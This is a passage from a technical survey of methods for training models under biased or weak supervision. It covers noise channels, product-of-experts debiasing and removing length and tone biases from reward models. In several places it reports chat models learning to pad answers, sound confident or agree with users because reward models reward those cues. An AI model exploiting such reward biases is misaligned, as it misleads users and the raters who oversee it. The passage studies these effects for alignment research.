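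The loss reflects this. If the student gives an answer a probability p of being true, the predicted probability of a "correct" label is 0.6 + 0.3p for a confident answer and 0.1 + 0.7p for a plain one. As Zhang and colleagues show, the slope of the forward-corrected loss with respect to the logit is p − q. Here q is the probability that the answer is true once the label is taken into account, which Bayes' rule gives from p and the channel. (Methods based on expectation-maximisation use the same q as a corrected label.) For a student that is undecided, with p = 0.5, the numbers are:

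| Answer | Label | Predicted probability of that label | Loss | q | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | "correct" | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Confident | "incorrect" | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
| Plain | "correct" | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.39 |
| Plain | "incorrect" | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.18 | +0.32 |

Under ordinary training, the loss would be 0.69 in every row and the slope would be −0.5 or +0.5. With the channel, a "correct" label on a confident answer has a fifth of its ordinary effect. An "incorrect" label on a confident answer has three times the effect of a "correct" one, because this supervisor seldom rejects a confident answer that is true.

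Suppose the designer overlooks tone and uses a single channel. If half the answers are confident, and half of both the confident and the plain answers are true, the supervisor accepts 85% of true answers and 35% of false ones overall. The table shows the probability of being true that a student with unlimited data would learn for each group. The third column uses those overall rates, and the fourth uses a channel estimated with Patrini and colleagues' method. The last column uses a product of experts with a calibrated tone-only model, which predicts "correct" with a probability of 0.75 for confident answers and 0.45 for plain ones.

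| Answers | Ordinary training | One channel, overall rates | One channel, estimated | One channel per tone | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, true | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Confident, false | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Plain, true | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Plain, false | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

A single channel with the right overall rates leaves the student's predictions uncertain on confident false answers. The estimated channel does worse than no correction because the method estimates it from the clearest examples of each label, which are confident true answers and plain false ones. The estimated rate at which the supervisor accepts false answers is therefore only 10%, so the correction treats his labels on confident false answers as reliable. Estimating a separate channel for each tone would solve this, but the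 designer would have to know that tone matters.

Goldberger and Ben-Reuven extended their layer so that the channel can depend on the input. This brings back the problem of the bias-only model that learns too much, because a flexible enough channel can fit the labels without the student. So researchers usually add outside information. Song and colleagues describe one method that pretrains its networks on a small set of correct labels, and another in which people rule out confusions they consider impossible. In weak-to-strong training, *Trust Functions* (2026) uses correctly labelled examples to train a network that predicts, from the weak teacher's internal activations, whether each of the teacher's labels is right.

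### A limited channel and an unlimited product

In the last table, the product of experts gives the right verdict for every group, and its tone-only model needed only the supervisor's labels. Estimating the channel's four rates, however, requires some knowledge of the truth. A hundred confident answers known to be false would be enough to estimate the 0.6 rate to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error). In this example, if the other rate is correct, any estimate between 0.3 and 0.9 is enough to make the student reject the confident false answers and accept the true ones.

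The two methods differ more on answers that are obviously true or false. For a confident answer, the channel keeps the predicted probability of a "correct" label between 0.6 and 0.9, however sure the student is. A product has no such limits and can approach 0 or 1. Suppose the student recognises a confident answer as nonsense and gives it a probability of 0.01, but the supervisor marks it "correct":

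| | Predicted probability of "correct" | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.99 |
| Product of experts | 0.03 | 3.53 | −0.97 |
| Channel for confident answers | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.005 |

The product pulls the student towards the wrong label almost as hard as ordinary training does, and about 200 times as hard as the channel. The channel already allows for a supervisor who accepts 60% of confident falsehoods, so it can account for one more such label without moving the student much. This is also why the product leaves confident false answers at 0.33 in the earlier table, while the channel lets the student reach 0.

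The channel's tolerance is a drawback when the student is wrong. If the student gives a plain false answer a probability of 0.99 and the supervisor correctly labels it "incorrect", the slope is 0.03 with the channel and 0.99 with the product. Forward correction uses the student's own predictions to discount labels, so the student may be slow to unlearn a mistake it starts out confident in.

They also differ in how they treat any real connection between the cue and the truth. Suppose 80% of confident answers are true, and the student gives a particular one a 70% chance of being true. The supervisor accepts answers like this one 81% of the time, compared with 84% for confident answers in general, so the product gives it a probability of 0.45 and rejects it. The product in effect compares each confident answer's chance of being true with the average for confident answers. The channel gives 0.70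 because it corrects only for the supervisor's use of tone and keeps any real connection between tone and truth.

The channel does not help with a shortcut in correctly labelled data, however. If the labels are right, T leaves every class unchanged, so forward correction becomes ordinary training and the student would still learn that "nobody" means contradiction. The product, or another method that reduces what the student learns from the cue, is needed instead.

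The product can also be the right form for a mistaken supervisor, depending on how he makes his mistakes. Suppose he weighs the evidence sensibly but adds a fixed bonus for a confident tone, so that the log-odds of his saying "correct" are the log-odds of the answer being true, plus 1.1 if it sounds confident. He then accepts 75% of confident answers that have a 50% chance of being true, but only 3% of those that have a 1% chance. A bias-only model that outputs 0.75 for confident answers supplies exactly this bonus, and the main model learns the right probabilities. Common models of human preferences add scores in the same way. The fixed channel would be the wrong choice for this supervisor. He accepts 43% of confident answers that have a 20% chance of being true, and a student trained with a floor of 0.6 would assign all of them a probability of zero.

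So the choice depends on how the supervisor judges confident answers that are obviously false. If he accepts many of them, perhaps because he doesn't check confident answers at all, the channel fits his behaviour better. If he nearly always catches them and tone sways him only in close cases, the product fits better. A designer can find out which fits by checking his verdicts on a small set of such answers.

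## Using the weak supervisor itself as the bias expert

The loss shows why using the weak supervisor as the bias expert fails, though no published experiment appears to have tested this. The method is appealing because in weak-to-strong experiments, the researchers already have the supervisor, a small model that makes all of its own errors, so they would not have to name a cue or build a separate bias-only model. They would freeze the supervisor, multiply its probabilities by the student's, and train the student on the supervisor's labels.

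### Soft labels

Burns and colleagues used soft labels, which are class probabilities, on their language tasks. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.7 probability of being correct, or log-odds of 0.85. This probability is both the training label and the bias expert's prediction. If the student's log-odds are m, the combined prediction has log-odds of m + 0.85. The loss is lowest when the combined prediction equals the label, so the best value of m is 0.

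The same happens with every other label. As with any bias expert that fully imitates the labeller, the student does best by giving each class the same probability. With two balanced classes, its accuracy is then 50%. If the supervisor's accuracy is 70% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is −1.

Training also removes the student's initial correct predictions. If the student starts by giving the answer a probability of 0.1, the combined prediction is 0.21 and the slope is −0.49, which pushes the student up towards 0.5. If it starts at 0.9, the slope is +0.25, which pushes it down. This doesn't show up in the training loss, because the minimum for this label is 0.61, the same as under ordinary training.

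Changing the supervisor's weight in the product doesn't help the student separate the supervisor's errors from its correct judgments. If g is the exponent on the supervisor's probabilities, the student's best log-odds are (1 − g) times the supervisor's. With g = 0.8, the student agrees with the supervisor on every answer but is less confident, and with g = 1.2, it disagrees on every answer.

### Hard labels

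A hard label gives only the class that the supervisor considers most likely. Burns and colleagues used such labels for chess, where the supervisor supplied a single move. A hard label assigns the chosen class a probability of 1, which is higher than the supervisor's own probability, so the student still has something to learn. For an undecided student, the size of the gradient is 1 minus the supervisor's probability for its chosen label. That is 0.30 where the supervisor is 70% sure and 0.05 where it is 95% sure, compared with 0.50 for both under ordinary training.

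Training therefore concentrates on the labels that are most likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, so about 30% of the labels given with 70% confidence would be wrong, and about 5% of those given with 95% confidence. If there are 500 labels of each kind and the student is undecided, wrong labels supply 17.5% of the total gradient in ordinary training and 26% when the supervisor is in the product.

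The gradient also always points towards the supervisor's label, so with enough data and training, the student copies that label wherever it can predict it. Burns and colleagues note that ordinary training has the same endpoint, and a student can beat its supervisor partly because training stops well before that point. Product-of-experts training makes the early steps less useful because it takes more of the signal from doubtful labels.

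### Why Sanh and colleagues' weak model works

Sanh and colleagues also used a small model trained on the whole task as their bias-only model. It helped because they compared its predictions with correct labels. They checked that MNLI has many examples on which this weak model is confident but wrong, because those examples teach the main model not to rely on the bias. A supervisor's predictions always match its own hard labels, so when those labels are the standard, there are no such examples.

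For example, their small model wrongly predicted contradiction for the pair about Jon standing in silence. Suppose it gave contradiction a probability of 0.95 and split the rest equally. With the correct label, an undecided main model gets a gradient of 0.975 towards entailment. If the label had also come from the small model, the gradient would be 0.05 towards contradiction.

A weak supervisor is also usually right, so removing everything it predicts would remove much of the task even if all the training labels were correct. This happened with Sanh and colleagues' 41-million-parameter weak model.

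Sanh and colleagues saw a milder version of this in reading comprehension. Product-of-experts training lowered BERT's F1 score from 88.7 to 83.1 on ordinary passages and raised it only from 54.0 to 54.9 on passages with misleading sentences. Adding back some ordinary training loss improved both scores, to 86.5 and 56.8. They suggest that the weak model had learned more useful information on this task, so removing all of it hurt performance.

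### Adding trusted labels

The most direct fix is to train the product of the student's and supervisor's predictions on trusted labels instead of the supervisor's labels. The student then learns to correct the supervisor's errors, but its own predictions may make little sense without the supervisor's.

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.95, and 90% of such answers are true. The student learns log-odds of 2.20 − 2.94, or about −0.75, which is a probability of 0.32. Combining this with the supervisor's prediction corrects the supervisor's slight overconfidence and gives the correct 0.90. Used alone, the student would reject an answer that is very likely true.

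Keeping the supervisor means running it on every new input. This takes little compute if the supervisor is a small model, but a human supervisor would have to judge each input or be replaced by a model that imitates them. A designer with enough trusted labels could fine-tune the student on them instead, so the ensemble is mainly worth considering when there are too few of those labels to teach the whole task.

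Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, come closest to testing this with the weak model dropped. They fine-tuned a language model on worked solutions, then continued training it together with a copy from before the fine-tuning. They combined the two models' logits with equal weight and trained the combination to predict the next token of the reference solution. Afterwards they kept only the stronger model. With a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 69.1%, compared with 64.2% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same length. Some of the gain came from a rule for choosing training examples. On three of the benchmarks, mixing alone raised the average from 54.4% to 58.2%, and adding the selection rule raised it to 59.9%.

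Two of their other results are less encouraging for using a supervisor as the weak model. Training updated both models, but a supervisor would have to stay frozen to remain the supervisor. When they froze the weak model, the strong model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 65.8% to 63.2% during this stage, whereas it rose to 68.8% when both models were updated. The method also needs two models that differ clearly. When the weak model came from only 18 training steps before the strong one, accuracy dropped to 48.4%.

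Ai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WDL-OPD*, derive what a student learns beside a frozen model when the student's logits have weight λ and the frozen model's have weight 1 − λ. If the combination can match the training target exactly, then in log-odds

student = target + ((1 − λ) / λ) · (target − frozen model)

With equal weights, a target of 2 and a frozen supervisor at 1, the student learns 3, overshooting the target in the direction away from the supervisor. If the target is the supervisor's own soft label, the difference between them is 0 and the student copies the supervisor. The plain product, which gives both models a weight of 1, leaves the student undecided in that case. Neither version corrects anything unless the target contains information that the supervisor lacks.

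Letting the second model change avoids the fixed formula but makes it hard to predict which model will learn what. In one experiment by Ai and colleagues, the second model rose from 54.4% to 68.5% on MATH500, while the model it was meant to help finished at 64.0%. Ai and colleagues therefore recommend testing both models before choosing one, which again requires correct answers to test against.

### A narrower expert

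The other way to avoid the degenerate result is to subtract less than the whole supervisor. For example, the supervisor may judge the evidence sensibly but add 1.1 to his log-odds when an answer sounds confident. If the evidence puts a confident answer at log-odds of −0.25, a probability of 0.44, he gives it log-odds of 0.85, a probability of 0.70. The table shows what a student learns when trained on his soft labels alongside different frozen models.

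| Frozen model in the product | Its log-odds | Student's log-odds | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor himself | 0.85 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A model of the tone bonus only | 1.10 | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| A less capable supervisor with the same bonus | 1.00 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| A less capable supervisor with a bonus of 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The second row is the ideal case, but someone has to know that tone causes the error.

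Limiting the expert's capacity instead, as researchers do for unknown biases, is riskier here. When a very small model trained on the supervisor's labels disagrees with the supervisor, the supervisor may have noticed something the model didn't capture, or may have made a more complicated mistake. We could tell these cases apart with correct labels, but not with the supervisor's own labels, because the supervisor is right by definition when judged against them.

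When correct labels are available, making the expert narrower seems to help. Jeon and colleagues used bias experts that each concentrate on the easy examples of one class, and reached 72.6% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI. Using Sanh and colleagues' broader weak model with the same mix of product and ordinary loss gave results 4.7 points lower on HANS and 0.6 higher on MNLI.

### Subtracting a weaker model

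The last two rows of the table use a second, less capable supervisor. The student learns the difference between the two supervisors' log-odds, so a mistake they share cancels out. Nobody has to identify the mistake, but it must be about equally strong in both supervisors to cancel. In the last row, tone affects the weaker supervisor less, so some of the bias remains and the student still accepts the answer.

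Subtraction of this kind first became popular as a way to generate text. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) scores each possible next token by a larger model's log-probability minus a smaller model's. It considers only tokens that are reasonably likely under the larger model, because the difference alone can give nonsense a high score. A nonsense token with a probability of 0.001 under the larger model and 0.00001 under the smaller has a ratio of 100, while a sensible token with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 has a ratio of 1.25.

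*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses this to produce training data for a stronger student. The two weak models are the same 3-billion-parameter model after and before preference training. Its score for a token can be written as

log P(after) − (1 − α) · log P(before)

where α = 1 gives ordinary generation. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best, so subtracting 50–70% of the earlier model's log-probability was better than subtracting all of it.

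The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the resulting responses and then trained it to prefer those responses to its own. Its average score on two chat benchmarks rose from 35.2 to 52.7. Fine-tuning on the trained weak model's ordinary responses gave a score of only 35.9. On AlpacaEval 2, one of the two benchmarks, the student's win rate rose by 21.7 points, but by only 10.7 after correcting for response length. If preference training strengthened a preference for long answers, subtracting the earlier model may not remove it.

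A second approach adds the difference to the student's own logits, which avoids losing what both weak models get right. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, build a training target from

student's original logits + α · (better weak model − worse weak model)

and train the student towards it on text that the student generates. They argue that whatever the two weak models agree on reflects their shared limits, so the subtraction removes it. Agreement can equally reflect shared knowledge, but the student's original logits can supply that.

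One experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and weak models of 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The student's average accuracy on four mathematics competitions rose from 17.0% to 23.0%, although the weak models scored only 14.9% and 1.7%. Almost half of that gain came from one competition, and the student's average on code rose by only 1.2 points. Its mathematics accuracy rose much more, to 51.8%, when the weak models were a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Directly imitating the version after reinforcement learning gave 46.5%. But that version had learned from problems with checkable answers, so its training had already used correct labels.

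Some theory supports the idea. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) studies a student trained to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. For logistic regression, it proves that the gap between the teachers can be enough to improve the student with high probability, even if both teachers are worse than the student. According to *Allspark* (2026), recent weak-to-strong methods often transfer a change the weak model learned, rather than its whole behaviour.

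These results concern general ability, and we can't tell from the scores whether a particular shared error cancelled out. The methods also need a suitable pair of weak models, but a human rater has no earlier checkpoint to subtract. A designer could compare experienced raters with novices, but this would remove a preference for confident answers only if both groups had it to about the same degree.

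### The product confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried a loss that also multiplies the supervisor's and student's probabilities, but uses the product as the training target instead of the prediction. For each example, they rescaled the product and trained the student alone towards it. They treated the target as fixed at each step, so the student could not reduce the loss by changing the target.

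The table compares the slopes for a soft label of 0.7. A negative slope pushes the student's probability up, and a positive one pushes it down.

| Student's probability | Ordinary training | Supervisor as bias expert | Product confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.01 |
| 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 |

The last two columns add up to the ordinary slope in every row. With the supervisor as bias expert, training pulls the student towards 0.5. The product confidence loss always pushes the student towards the supervisor's side, but barely when the student confidently disagrees. When the student and supervisor agree, this loss makes the student more confident than the supervisor.

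This can protect a student that starts with confident, correct predictions, but it protects confident mistakes just as well. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly concludes that training on a mixture of original data and weak labels generally doesn't converge on the truth if both are biased, however much data there is.

In preliminary experiments, the product confidence loss consistently beat ordinary training on two language tasks, but it did much worse than Burns and colleagues' main confidence loss, which mixes the weak labels with the student's own predictions after rounding them to 0 or 1. They didn't fully tune the product loss, and thought it might still suit text generation because it treats each example separately. Replacing the product with a geometric mean gave no improvement. One likely reason is that, with the geometric mean, the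 student stops changing only when its probabilities equal the supervisor's, which is also where ordinary training leads.

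## Separating length and other known rater biases from quality

A preference for longer responses is the best-studied rater bias that a designer can name and measure before training. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters preferred the longer response in 66% of the test comparisons in OpenAssistant, a public set of rated conversations. Some of that preference is reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more useful detail. But a reward model trained on such comparisons can learn to reward length itself, and a chat assistant trained with that model then learns to pad its answers.

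### Why quality and length scores form a product of experts

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. It gives each response a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns log-odds into a probability. The difference between the scores is therefore the log-odds of the preference. If each score is the sum of a quality score q and a length score ℓ, the log-odds are

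[q(A) − q(B)] + [ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)]

Each bracket gives the log-odds that a Bradley-Terry model would predict from one of the two scores alone. A product of experts adds its experts' log-odds, so a reward model that adds the two scores is a product of experts.

Suppose B is slightly better but A is much longer. The quality score favours B by 0.5, which alone would give A a 0.38 probability of being chosen. The length score favours A by 1, which alone would give A a probability of 0.73. Together they give A log-odds of 0.5, or a probability of 0.62, so the rater will probably choose the worse answer. If the designer drops the length score after training, the remaining reward model scores B higher.

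This algebra holds whatever the two scores measure. The difficult part is getting the length effect into one score and keeping it out of the other.

### A small expert with noisy input

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used a main expert with 7 billion parameters and a bias-only expert with 560 million. Both received the same responses, but the researchers added random noise to the bias-only expert's input, which obscures the meaning of the words without changing their number. They also gave the bias-only expert a higher learning rate, because small models with high learning rates tend to learn simple patterns. They trained the experts together on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, then kept only the main expert.

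The paper's formula adds the logarithms of the two rewards. Some of the rewards it reports are negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so it is unclear exactly what the experiments computed. Adding the rewards themselves would give the product described above.

The researchers then used the main expert as the reward in PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They started from Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training with an ordinary reward model made its responses 34% longer on average, while training with the main expert made them only 14% longer. Human judges gave the model trained with the main expert a 57.5% win rate against the other, counting ties as half a win.

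The bias-only expert probably had not isolated length, however. In tests across several model sizes, its accuracy at predicting the raters' choices was always within a point of the main expert's. At the largest size, the bias-only expert scored 66.7% and the main expert 67.5%. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) reports that raters preferred the longer response in 58% of comparisons in a test set from the same Anthropic data, so length alone could not explain the bias-only expert's 66.7%. The main expert also lost no accuracy, which suggests that both experts learned largely the same things. Consistent with this, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one main expert, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another.

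### One model with two heads

*ODIN* uses a single language model with two output layers, called heads. One head computes the quality score and the other the length score, both from the same internal features, and the Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum. That loss doesn't determine which head learns what, so the method adds a second term:

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

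Here corr is the Pearson correlation across a training batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when length has a correlation of 1 with the length score and 0 with the quality score. A third term pushes the two heads' weights towards being orthogonal, so that the heads rely on different features. The designer discards the length head before reinforcement learning.

The researchers trained the model on 22,065 OpenAssistant comparisons, starting from the chat model Vicuna-7B. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting the raters' choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

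The quality head still favoured the longer response in a pair. It agreed with the raters on 82% of the pairs where they preferred the longer response, but only 45% of those where they preferred the shorter one. These figures imply that it chose the longer response about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model and 66% for the raters. The correlation covers responses to many prompts, so it can be close to zero even when the model favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

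The researchers trained many chat models by reinforcement learning, using PPO and a second algorithm, ReMax, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Since GPT-4 also favours long answers, they compared models whose responses had similar average lengths. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, models trained with the ODIN reward did better than models trained with an ordinary reward model, with or without a length penalty. Eight students who rated a smaller sample also preferred the ODIN models' answers.

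### Learning the shape of the length effect

A Pearson correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, but the effect of length may be curved. Zhao and colleagues learn its shape from the data, in three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the length bias.
2. They train a small network to predict that model's reward from the number of tokens alone.
3. They continue training the reward model on the raters' preferences, with a penalty on the correlation between its reward and the small network's prediction. Training switches between the two models every eight steps, so the small network can follow changes in the reward model.

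The small network is strictly a bias-only model, because length is its only input. But the method never adds the network's output to the reward model's score, so it is not a product of experts. The learned curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

The researchers compared the method with others on Anthropic's data, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the raters, in per cent.

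| Reward model | All pairs | Pairs where raters preferred the longer response | Pairs where raters preferred the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| With a length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 |
| Bias fitting | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |

The raters chose the longer response 58% of the time, the ordinary reward model about 65%, and the bias-fitting model about 57%. An ordinary reward model can exaggerate the raters' preference for length because it always picks the response more likely to win, and bias fitting removed most of that exaggeration. We can't tell from these figures whether it also removed the raters' own bias, because the raters' choices are the standard of accuracy.

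Zhao and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of eight responses and to relabel 8,000 comparisons for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning stage. After DPO with these labels, responses averaged 174 tokens, compared with 254 when the ordinary reward model supplied the labels. The length-adjusted win rate against the starting model was 62.2%, compared with 58.6% for the ordinary reward model's labels. They didn't test their reward model with PPO, which takes a lot of compute.

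They acknowledge that human preferences may partly depend on length, since people often want a thorough answer. If so, the reward should have some correlation with length.

### Over-correction when length goes with quality

A simple linear example shows what can go wrong. For a pair of responses, let L be how much longer A is than B, on a convenient scale, and let q be how much better it is. The rater adds a bonus for length, so his log-odds of preferring A are q + 0.5L. Longer answers also tend to be better in this data:

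q = 0.6L + u

where u is the part of the quality difference that has nothing to do with length. The rater's log-odds are then 1.1L + u.

If the designer first fits a length-only model to the rater's choices, that model learns log-odds of about 1.1L. (The fitted coefficient would be somewhat smaller than 1.1, because leaving u out of a logistic model shrinks it.) The main model then has to supply only u, because the length-only model has absorbed not just the rater's bias of 0.5L but also the 0.6L that reflects real quality.

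The table shows the probability of preferring A for two pairs in which A is much longer, with L = 2.

| | u | Based on true quality | Rater | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is thorough and better than B | −0.4 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| A is padded and worse than B | −1.6 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

The main model corrects the rater's mistake on the padded answer, but it also rejects the thorough one, which the rater had judged correctly.

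Over-correction can be worse than no correction. Suppose u follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and A is longer by L = 1. A model that always picks the response the rater is more likely to choose selects the worse response in 14% of such pairs, while the main model does so in 23%. With the same link between length and quality, full correction would help only if the rater's length bonus were above about 1.06, roughly twice its value here.

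Training both models together doesn't solve the problem, because any division of the total length effect of 1.1 between them fits the rater's choices equally well, as with learned-mixin's gate. ODIN and bias fitting choose a division by requiring the quality score to be uncorrelated with length, which again leaves only u in that score.

Dividing the 1.1 correctly takes information from outside the ordinary comparisons, because more labels from the same rater on ordinary pairs would only make the estimate of the 1.1 more precise. One source is pairs of equally good responses that differ in length. With L = 1, the rater would choose the longer response in 62% of these pairs, which gives the bonus of 0.5 directly. A thousand such pairs would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.07 (one standard error). Another source is a set of trusted quality judgments on ordinary pairs, which would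 give the 0.6. From either figure, the designer can work out that the length-only model's probabilities should be raised to the power 0.5 / 1.1, or about 0.45, so that the main model learns q.

Some recent reward models over-correct for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). A model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. The oldest of the five chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for wordiness, chose the correct answer less often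 when it was wordy, and sometimes preferred the shorter incorrect answer.

### Removing several cues from the representation

Work since 2025 also covers formatting, tone and agreement with the user. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), replaces correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships because it is zero only when two quantities are independent. The designer specifies an attribute for each pair of responses, such as which one is longer. A small network learns to predict this attribute from the reward model's internal representation of the pair. Training then discourages the reward model from encoding information that allows this prediction, while the usual loss teaches it the raters' preferences. The researchers report better results than earlier debiasing methods for length,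 formatting and agreement with the user.

The method can handle more kinds of bias than ODIN, but it has the same problem when a cue also reflects quality. In the example above, a reward that is completely independent of length can depend only on u. A constant sets how strongly training penalises mutual information, and the raters' labels alone aren't enough to choose that constant.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, split the representation into a part that may vary with a named attribute and a part that must be independent of it, then train the reward model on only the independent part. They prove that, with unlimited data and under certain conditions, this procedure recovers all the information independent of the attribute.

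To test their reward model on agreement with the user, the researchers took questions in which the user suggests an answer and planted the phrase "Yes, you are right" so that it usually appeared in the preferred response. They then weakened this link in the test data by varying amounts. In the worst case, their reward model was 63% accurate, compared with 47% for an ordinary one and 49% for random rewards. The result is encouraging, but the test used one fixed phrase, and real flattery is much more varied.

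A second theorem covers biases that nobody has named. It requires several raters, each of whose scores is a weighted sum of the underlying factors. Every rater must care about all the factors that make up real quality, and no unwanted factor may influence all of them. The method can then keep the factors that the raters share. If all of them like long answers, the method treats length as part of quality. The researchers tested only the version with a named attribute.

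Other methods specify the cue through examples. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), for instance, fine-tunes reward models on counterfactual pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together. This reduced the models' skew towards longer responses from 60.1% to 45.2%, while human raters' skew was 33.7%.

### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model for every new bias is expensive, so some methods change its internal activations when it scores a response. Fein and colleagues collect the activations for two sets of responses that differ in one cue, such as wordy and concise versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p for that cue. They then replace each activation h with

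h − α(p · h)p

before the model computes its reward. With α = 1, this removes everything that lies along the direction p.

The method worked well for length. When the reward models chose the best of 64 responses, the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The method also reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty, a bias much like the credulous rater's preference for confident answers. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Removing the directions for length, uncertainty and answer position together lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

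The right removal strength, α, depends on the model. In a test of whether reward models prefer high stated confidence only for correct answers, full removal raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model. In another, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it at 0.35. Choosing α therefore required questions with known answers.

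Agreement with the user was harder to remove. On questions they could answer correctly on their own, reward models still preferred agreement in 24% to 63% of cases when the user suggested a wrong answer. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other harm. The models probably represent agreeing with a correct user and agreeing with a mistaken one in similar ways.

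Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edited individual neurons instead. They chose five cues: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each cue, they found the neurons whose activations correlated with it most strongly and fixed those activations at their median values, so that they no longer varied between responses. This affected less than 2% of the neurons. They used 500 examples from a benchmark with correct preferences to decide how many neurons to fix for each cue.

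The effect differed between the two reward models they edited. The first chose the longer response in 54.9% of comparisons before editing and 51.7% afterwards. When they used it to label data for DPO, the resulting chat model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. After editing, the second still chose the longer response in 63% of comparisons. It had far fewer fixed neurons, because the benchmark examples had favoured a lighter edit.

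They also tested local regression, an earlier correction by Huang and colleagues that estimates the effect of length from responses of similar length and subtracts it. This raised the second reward model's accuracy from 50% to 80% on pairs where the worse response had the more attractive style, but lowered it from 88% to 60% on pairs where the better response did. A correction this strong makes the model favour plain answers, much as the main model in the linear example favoured short ones.

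### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Cues such as length, tone and formatting are correlated, so suppressing one can increase a model's reliance on another. In one of Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, correcting only for length raised the average number of exclamation marks in the chat model's responses from 0.50 to more than 0.60.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a more serious case when they used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a recent reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. As they raised the penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Expressing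 doubt takes more words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and response length would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from an over-correction or a shift to another bias, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known. The outcome also depends on which responses the language model produces when it optimises the new reward.

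They re-tested local regression on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, the four newer models all ended up favouring shorter answers on a set of general chat prompts, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to rule out both over-correction and a shift to another bias.

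They recommend using the corrected reward model to select responses or train a language model, then measuring at least length, confidence and agreement with the user in the results. This check also requires the developer to name the biases in advance, because it can detect only shifts towards traits the developer measures.

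## Counterfactual examples against known heuristics

Designers who know which heuristic a model is likely to learn can change the training data instead of the loss by adding examples in which the heuristic gives the wrong answer. Most of these are edited copies of existing examples. Researchers call these copies counterfactual because each shows what the label would be if one thing about the original were different.

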